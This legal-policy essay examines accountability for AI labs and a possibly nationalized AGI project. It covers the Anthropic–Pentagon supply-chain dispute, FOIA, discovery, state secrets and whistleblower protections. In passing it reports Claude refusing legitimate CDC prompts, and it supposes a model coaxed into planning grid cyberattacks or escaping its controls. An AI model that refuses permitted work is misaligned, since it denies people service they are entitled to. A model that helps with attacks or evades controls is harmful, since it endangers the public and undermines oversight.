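The Stored Communications Act of 1986 might prevent a lab from selling its chat logs to an agency, because it forbids many communications companies to give the government their customers' messages without legal process. It isn't clear whether the act always covers conversations with a chatbot. The law also leaves data brokers largely free to sell information they collected from apps and websites.

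A nationalized project would have its own users' conversations without needing to buy them. It could also buy everyone else's data and search it with an unusually powerful model.

### Which users gain and which lose

If a nationalized project offered a service open to the public, constitutional rights would most help Americans who had unpopular opinions or needed the service for their work. A court could order the project to restore access to people it cut off for their beliefs. If Congress allowed the project to close accounts only for cause, users would also get a hearing before losing access. Customers of a private lab don't have these constitutional protections, so if the lab cuts them off, they have to hope a rival will accept them.

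People who have more to fear from the state than from a company would probably be worse off under a nationalized project. A journalist might not want the government to have her notes about a confidential source, and an immigrant without legal status might not want to ask a government chatbot about deportation. A private lab could also misuse these conversations, but it couldn't prosecute or deport anyone. The police might need a warrant to get the conversations from a private lab, whereas a government that ran the chatbot would already have them.

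The Constitution would give foreigners abroad almost no protection, even though the American government would have their conversations. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory don't have rights under the Constitution. If the government banned an Australian in Sydney from its chatbot for her opinions, she would be no better off than if a company had done it.

A classified project might have no public users. The people affected would be those whose data it analyzed or whom officials investigated because of its output. Those in the United States would have constitutional rights against it, but most would never learn they had a reason to sue.

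## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they were cutting Anthropic off from government work, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. Because the announcement was public, Anthropic could easily tell that it had a reason to sue. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on Hegseth's actions. The case is the most direct recent test of whether an AI company should answer to the officials who buy from it, and what it can do when it disagrees with them.

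### The contract and the two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the two sides fell out. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

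These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so the company would probably never have known if a military unit had secretly broken them. The Pentagon didn't seem to mind the limits, since it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also worried that AI made kinds of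 surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Anthropic was too dangerous to work with and that Claude was too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

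The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 2 Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a security risk, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Michael now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

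### Two statutes and two rulings

Supply chain designations exist to keep sabotaged products out of government systems. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before Hegseth applied them to Anthropic. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
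| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system | A person may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise manipulate a system, or extract data |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin had blocked the government's measures since March 26. In August she held that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have let the company respond before punishing it. She also held that the statute, which is about covert sabotage, didn't apply to Anthropic because the company had stated its terms openly.

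By then the government had stopped defending Michael's warning that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, after the company showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Any AI supplier could do that, but the government said it distrusted Anthropic in particular, partly because of what the company had told the press.

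Hegseth also skipped steps that Congress had put in the law as a check. Section 3252 lets a secretary exclude a company without the usual hearing, but he must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any milder measures. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote this one while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The committees didn't ask for more information, so these omissions were exposed only through a lawsuit.

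The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so the Pentagon didn't have to show a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more.

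CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's objection that the majority's reading turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The text partly supports the majority, since Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate". But the reading is very broad, because nearly every software company can change its next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would also count as a risk.

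The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case involved a different statute. That difference explains why the courts could disagree about what a supply chain risk is, but it is a weaker explanation for their disagreement about retaliation. Lin found that Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, even though both designations came from the same official in the same week. Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained the most openly hostile language, and this may account for some of the difference.

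The courts split over due process as well. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of advance notice because the situation was urgent, as a war against Iran began within days of the dispute. It added that Anthropic had been able to respond afterward but had not changed Hegseth's mind. Lin saw no urgency because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic didn't meet. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas made the best point for the government that day when he said AI changes so fast that the model the Pentagon would need in three months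 would be totally different from the one it had. The Pentagon could therefore learn little about the next Claude by testing the current one.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026). The petition was still pending at that point. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but civilian agencies can still use it.

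### Who should set the terms

Hegseth wrote in his post that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Altman, whose company announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, has also argued that elected officials should have the final say. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

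This seems right for decisions on the battlefield. A commander shouldn't have to phone a company during an attack. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders proposed something like that in December 2025, when they discussed how the Pentagon could get an exception to the two limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei says he accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and says his limits concern broad categories of use.

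The argument is much weaker for surveillance. Voters can't punish officials for a secret program, as the bulk collection of phone records showed. Elected officials also have to stay within the powers Congress gives them. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

Anthropic's simplest defense is that a seller can refuse a buyer's terms. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, it's hard to see how the company had a veto over the military.

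But if the Pentagon could replace Anthropic so easily, the refusal also did little to protect Americans from surveillance, and would have done more only if rival labs had refused too. Companies might also lose the right to refuse when the government needs a product badly enough. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the act can force a company to drop its terms.

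One point in the Pentagon's favor is that a buyer can read a contract's restrictions in advance, but an AI model, unlike most products, might still refuse halfway through a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had legitimate reasons for asking. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military buyer could reasonably worry about a refusal in wartime. That worry would justify more testing or a different supplier, but it seems a poor reason to put an American company in the same category as a saboteur.

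A third view is that Congress should set the limits, not the Pentagon or Anthropic. A statute could bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and it would still apply after Hegseth and Amodei left their jobs. It would also make "all lawful uses" a stricter limit. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes already forbid a good deal, but the phrase protects people least where the law is silent or unclear, as with the location data that agencies buy from brokers. Using a model to combine such records into profiles of millions of people might be legal, or government lawyers might conclude in a secret opinion that it was. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

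Until Congress closes these gaps, letting the company refuse looks less dangerous than letting the Pentagon set the rule. The company can withhold only its own product, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere if the company makes a mistake. A Pentagon that sets the rule is deciding the limits of its own power, and the people it watches may never find out. Supporters of the Pentagon could reply that Congress knew about the gaps and left them open, so a company that fills them is overriding the legislature. But inaction is weak evidence of what Congress wants when the House passed a bill to restrict data purchases and the Senate never voted on it.

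### If the government had owned the model

If a nationalized project had built Claude and its director had raised the same two objections, Hegseth could have replaced the director immediately. The project couldn't have sued, because an office within the executive branch generally can't take its superiors to court over policy. The inspectors general whom Trump fired did sue, but over their own dismissals rather than over policy.

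Because Anthropic was a private company, Hegseth had to defend his decision to a judge. The government put its entire administrative record on the public docket, including months of emails, Michael's memo and the letters to Congress. Anthropic also had to give sworn statements about how it installs Claude and what it can control afterward. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities, which engineers on a classified project could hardly have done.

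Few companies could afford to do what Anthropic did. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's measures, and the company estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A smaller supplier might have signed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports the officials' warning that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, another lab with similar objections may decide not to raise them.

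Voters did not choose Anthropic's limits either. The company decided that its ban on mass surveillance would protect Americans but not foreigners, and it gave up most of its other restrictions in private negotiations. It could drop the remaining two without asking the public. Both courts had to decide whether the government could punish Anthropic for its position, so they had no reason to consider whether the limits themselves were right.

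## Information requests and lawsuits as routes to disclosure

Anthropic's lawsuit made months of Pentagon emails public, but Anthropic could sue only because the Pentagon had punished it. Someone with no legal claim can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which doesn't cover private companies. An outsider who wants a lab's internal documents, apart from what AI laws make the lab publish or its employees reveal, usually has to sue the lab and reach discovery, when each side can compel documents and testimony from the other.

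| | FOIA request to an agency | Lawsuit against a private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Almost anyone, including most foreigners, without giving a reason | Someone whom the lab has injured in a way the law recognizes |
| Cost | Often nothing, unless the requester has to sue | About $400 to file in federal court, then often millions for lawyers and experts |
| Time | 20 working days by law, often much longer in practice | Usually years |
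| What it produces | Existing records, minus the exempt parts | Documents, data and sworn answers to new questions |
| What the public sees | Whatever the agency releases | What the parties file openly or show at trial |

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to corporations that the government controls, so a nationalized lab couldn't avoid it just by becoming a company. But the act doesn't apply to White House units that only advise the president, so it may not cover the Super Intelligence Force.

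### From request to court review

If a journalist asked an openly run AGI agency for the results of a failed safety test, officials would have 20 working days to decide whether to release them, or 30 in unusual circumstances, such as when the records are in several offices. Officials could black out information covered by one of the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions. Since 2016, the act has allowed this only if they can foresee harm from releasing the information or another law forbids its release.

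If the agency refuses, the journalist has at least 90 days to appeal to a more senior official there. She can go to court if she loses the appeal or the agency misses its deadline. The agency then has to justify everything it withheld to a judge, who doesn't have to defer to its decision and can read the records in private. Taxpayers bear most of the cost of FOIA. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies spent about $661 million on it in fiscal 2025 and collected $2.5 million in fees.

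Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests that year. Of those they finished, they granted 9.5 percent in full and 37.7 percent in part, denied 3.2 percent in full under an exemption, and found no records for nearly 30 percent. They closed most of the rest for procedural reasons. The share granted in full had been 16 percent in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

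Simple requests took an average of 49 days. The backlog of overdue requests grew 27 percent to 339,671, and appeals to the Pentagon took an average of 195 days. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the office that mediates FOIA disputes, reports that full-time FOIA staff fell 16 percent across 25 large agencies. In August 2025, the Energy Department, a likely home for an AGI project, said it would close requests filed before October 2024 unless the requesters emailed to say they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

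A request to a secret military AGI project would be much less likely to succeed than the low rate of outright denials suggests. Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, many from people who wanted their own immigration files. Of the exemptions that agencies cited, 61 percent were for privacy and only 0.2 percent were for classified information.

### The exemptions that would cover an AGI project

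FOIA's Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified information. A judge can reject the classification, but judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm to national security. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but a requester who hasn't seen the document can rarely prove that officials broke this rule.

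Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The Atomic Energy Act protects nuclear weapon design data from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. A general-purpose model wouldn't count as nuclear data, but records of its work on a warhead could. Other statutes protect intelligence sources and methods, and let the Pentagon withhold some export-controlled military technical data even when it is unclassified. Declassifying an AGI project therefore wouldn't necessarily open its records to the public.

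Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from others. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country took in from food stamps. At the time, most courts usually treated commercial information that a company had to hand over as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information later. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the newspaper couldn't have the figures. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

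Labs can now share test results with an agency and have a good chance of keeping them from the public, if the results count as commercial information. This may encourage labs to tell officials more, but it also means officials could know about a dangerous result that voters can't discover. A nationalized project couldn't use Exemption 4 to withhold its own staff's work, because the government wouldn't have obtained that work from anyone else, but it could use the exemption for what its contractors submitted.

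Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act protects internal deliberations and legal advice. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group requested draft opinions concluding that a proposed rule on power plants' cooling water would jeopardize protected species. The agencies never adopted the drafts, and after the rule changed, they issued a final opinion that found no jeopardy. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the drafts could stay secret.

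An AGI agency could similarly withhold a draft assessment that called a model too dangerous to release, if managers sent it back for more work. The journalist would have a better chance of getting the test scores, because the exemption generally doesn't protect facts that officials can separate from opinions. But if the agency had classified the scores, it could withhold them under Exemption 1.

Agencies can also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency wouldn't say whether it had any. An agency running an unacknowledged AGI program would probably respond the same way. The requester could challenge the response in court, but she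 would have to argue without knowing whether the records existed.

An agency can lose the option of refusing to say whether it has records if officials discuss the subject in public. In 2013 an appeals court held that the CIA couldn't refuse to say whether it had any documents about drone strikes, because the president and other officials had publicly discussed them. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the case, still got very little, since courts later let the CIA withhold nearly all the documents.

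### From complaint to trial

A lawsuit against a private lab begins with a complaint that describes what the lab did and which law it broke. The lab usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Outsiders often need the lab's documents to make a plausible claim, but they can't demand those documents until they have made one.

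xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this trouble when it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers by hiring its employees. A judge dismissed the case twice, the second time for good. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI then asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees. xAI has appealed, but few people outside the industry could take that kind of risk.

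If the case isn't dismissed, the two sides demand documents from each other and question witnesses under oath. A protective order usually limits who can see confidential material and forbids them to use it outside the case. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. If neither side wins that way and they don't settle, the case goes to trial.

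### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning the charity into a business to enrich themselves. He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

The case revealed a lot about how OpenAI's leaders dealt with one another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, testified in a deposition about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, told the court that Altman tended to tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". Discovery also uncovered Brockman's private journal, in which he discussed the company's future as a nonprofit. A FOIA request probably would not have produced a similar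 journal from a government official, because a purely personal diary usually isn't an agency record.

Even a failed attempt to settle the lawsuit became public. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about settling. When Brockman suggested dropping the claims against the individuals, Musk threatened to make him and Altman the most hated men in America. The Next Web reports that the text appeared in a court filing, although the judge kept it from the jury.

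The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts the cutoff dates for the three claims between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk promised to appeal. The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so in Bovens's terms the case produced plenty of information and questioning but no judgment on their conduct.

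### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of articles to build their AI products. Other news organizations also sued, and the court combined their cases with authors' lawsuits. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, mostly ended the duty to save new logs on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep most of what it had already saved.

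Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search them itself and turn over only the relevant ones, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). National Law Review reports that Wang thought the privacy risks were acceptable because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the logs. The order shows that discovery can expose a company's customers as well as the company, since the users weren't parties to the case.

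The Times and its fellow plaintiffs learned about Brockman's journal from documents unsealed in Musk's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times, Authors Seek OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In March Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs parts of the journal and 88 million more logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

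In September 2026 the court unsealed filings that quoted internal messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" and posed an "existential threat" to publishers, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. Microsoft's data showed that people clicked through to the plaintiffs' sites 83 to 93 percent less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches. When a researcher told Brockman about a "hack" to get around the Times's paywall, he replied "ah nice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*.

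These messages are hard to reconcile with what the company has told the public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* argues that the company's AI training and use don't substitute for the original works or harm their markets. However, the Times's lawyers chose the most damaging quotations, and readers can't see much of the context. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's own evidence from the logs includes a count of only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations.

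Discovery also relies on companies to search their own files honestly. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, and said an employee's deposition contradicted what the company had told them about its ability to search its data. OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The newspapers could check OpenAI's account by questioning an employee under oath, which judges rarely let FOIA requesters do with government officials.

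Both sides asked for summary judgment on September 4, and Judge Stein had not ruled by November 2, nearly three years after the Times sued.

### What a lawsuit leaves closed

A plaintiff can demand only what is relevant to a claim. Musk's suit was mainly about a charity and the Times's about copyright, so they had little reason to find out whether OpenAI had ignored a failed test for dangerous capabilities. Someone who fears that an unreleased model will cause a catastrophe generally can't sue at all, because it hasn't injured her yet. A FOIA requester, by contrast, can ask about a risk before anyone is hurt.

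Because of protective orders, much of what the plaintiffs find never reaches the public. The Times's lawyers can read confidential OpenAI documents that its reporters can't. Most of the case materials were still sealed after the September release, according to a lawyer who spoke to Digiday, and the fight over unsealing them could take months.

Settlements can keep the remaining records closed for good. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about three months before a scheduled jury trial. The public learned the amount because a judge had to approve the deal, but it never heard the trial testimony. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide without revealing the terms. A grieving family has every right to settle, but other parents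 then learn less about what the companies knew.

### Suing the government

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the federal government has filed a brief supporting fair use for AI training, which OpenAI quotes in its defense against The New York Times. If the government owned the lab, it would be the defendant. The Times would have to bring its copyright claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no juries and couldn't order the project to stop copying. The newspaper could still ask for discovery, but if the project were classified, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security.

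The Supreme Court set the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said the report would reveal military secrets and refused to show it even to the trial judge, who then ruled for the widows.

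The Supreme Court reversed that decision, 6–3. It held that the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and that a judge must decide whether the claim is justified. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even alone. The justices upheld the claim without reading the report. The widows later settled for $170,000, $55,000 less than the trial judge had awarded them.

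In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report on the internet. It showed that the Air Force had failed to install heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. The widows had needed just this kind of evidence to prove negligence. The report gave no details of the secret equipment.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. In 2005 an appeals court rejected their claim, because officials could reasonably have feared that even ordinary details about the aircraft and its mission would help an enemy. That may be a fair reading of what officials believed during the Cold War, but it doesn't explain why a federal judge couldn't have read the report in private and given the widows the part about the heat shields.

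A report on an accident at a classified AGI project would be harder to separate in this way. The same pages might describe what the model could do, how it escaped its controls and which warnings the managers ignored. A judge would have to read them closely, probably with expert help, to decide what the victims could safely see. Judges now often examine secret evidence in private, but *Reynolds* doesn't guarantee that they will.

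Secrecy can also block a claim after the government has admitted that a program exists. When the Pentagon canceled the A-12 aircraft, its contractors argued that they had fallen behind because the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. After 20 years of litigation, the Supreme Court decided in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that judges couldn't resolve that argument without exposing state secrets. It left both sides roughly where they were when the lawsuit began, so the contractors couldn't get the money they claimed, and the government couldn't recover about $1.35 billion it had paid them.

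Private companies can also benefit from the state secrets privilege. Five men accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping to arrange CIA flights that took them to countries where interrogators tortured them. The government claimed the privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by a vote of 6–5, although much of the story was already public. A private lab that did secret work for the Pentagon could get the same protection.

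## Whistleblowers with clearances and whistleblowers at private labs

People who file FOIA requests or lawsuits have to know roughly what to ask for, and often only an insider can tell them. Suppose an engineer who tests new models finds that, after some coaxing, one of them will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple a power grid. Her managers add safeguards that she thinks anyone could get around, and tell outsiders that the tests went well. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a similar example for a private lab. Wherever she works, the engineer will want to make a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing for which the law forbids retaliation.

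### Reporting inside a classified project

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees. It protects reports of lawbreaking and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so the engineer wouldn't have to show that her managers had broken a law. If they punished her, she could complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board can order the agency to make amends and can discipline the officials who retaliated (Balser 2024, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*). She could appeal the board's decision to a federal court.

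But the 1989 act excludes everyone who works for an intelligence agency, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024). It also lets the president exclude any other unit that mainly conducts foreign intelligence, as long as the exclusion comes before the agency punishes a whistleblower. A president who could plausibly call an AGI project an intelligence unit could therefore deny its whole staff the act's protections.

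A project in the Energy Department or an ordinary part of the Pentagon would probably stay covered, and the engineer could lawfully take classified test results to an inspector general or the special counsel. Even there, the act leaves out political appointees and people with significant policy duties, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes, and the project's head of safety might be one of them. Some courts have also made it harder to prove retaliation for "duty speech", the reports an employee makes as part of her job, according to a statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office posted by Capitol Releases. That rule is for people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, but an agency might argue that it also applies to someone whose job is to find dangerous behavior in models.

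The engineer would also depend on officials whom the president can fire. In 2025 Trump dismissed the special counsel and a member of the board, and *Slaughter* has since made such removals much harder to challenge.

### The 1998 channel to Congress

If the project belonged to an intelligence agency, the engineer would use a procedure that Congress created in 1998. She would take her complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency with the supporting material, and the head has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects or misreports the complaint, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency head and follow the head's instructions for protecting classified material. The Congressional Research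 Service (2005) notes that the law gives intelligence whistleblowers access to Congress only through those committees, so she couldn't just show the results to her representative.

The complaint has to be about an "urgent concern". According to DeVine, that includes serious problems or lawbreaking in an intelligence activity, lying to Congress or deliberately withholding important facts from it, and retaliation for an earlier complaint. The engineer would have a strong case if the project's director had falsely told a congressional committee that the model passed its tests. She would have a weaker one if he had told the committee nothing and said he considered the safeguards adequate, because the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

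An agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the committees through the director of national intelligence. Complaints from the Pentagon's four intelligence agencies go through the defense secretary instead. In December 2026 the director was Jay Clayton, who also runs the Super Intelligence Force, and the defense secretary was Pete Hegseth. Either might have his own reasons to want an AGI project to continue.

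The best-known complaint made through this channel shows the channel's power and weakness. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, didn't send it to the committees within the required seven days. But Atkinson told them it existed, they obtained it in September, and the House impeached Trump in December. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

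Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so an agency head can no longer lawfully overrule them on that point. Congress didn't stop the president from firing them. Inspectors general also generally have to protect a complainant's identity, but DeVine points out that these provisions don't bind a journalist or member of Congress who learns the name.

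### Who decides whether the agency retaliated

The 1998 law gave intelligence employees a way to complain but no specific protection from punishment. Barack Obama added some protection in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress wrote that protection into law in 2014. Congress extended the protections for contractors in 2018. *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reproduces the current text, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety. So the engineer has protection on paper even if hiding the test result breaks no law.

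The statute leaves enforcement to the president. The engineer would first complain within her own agency. If she lost, she could ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies. The panel can recommend that the agency reinstate or compensate her, but the agency head decides whether to do it. Most federal employees can take such a complaint to a board and then appeal to federal court, but she has no equivalent option.

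The little available data on how these complaints end is discouraging. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that an unpublished review had examined 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had decided in the employee's favor only once, after 742 days. It would be surprising if nearly all of the other 189 complaints were baseless, though some surely were, since people also allege retaliation after fair dismissals. An engineer deciding whether to speak up would know that the agency judges its own conduct first.

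Her managers could also try to take away her security clearance. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court decided 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board couldn't review the reasons for the denial. The Board could check only such things as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the right procedure. The Court reasoned that predicting whether someone will keep secrets is a judgment for the executive branch.

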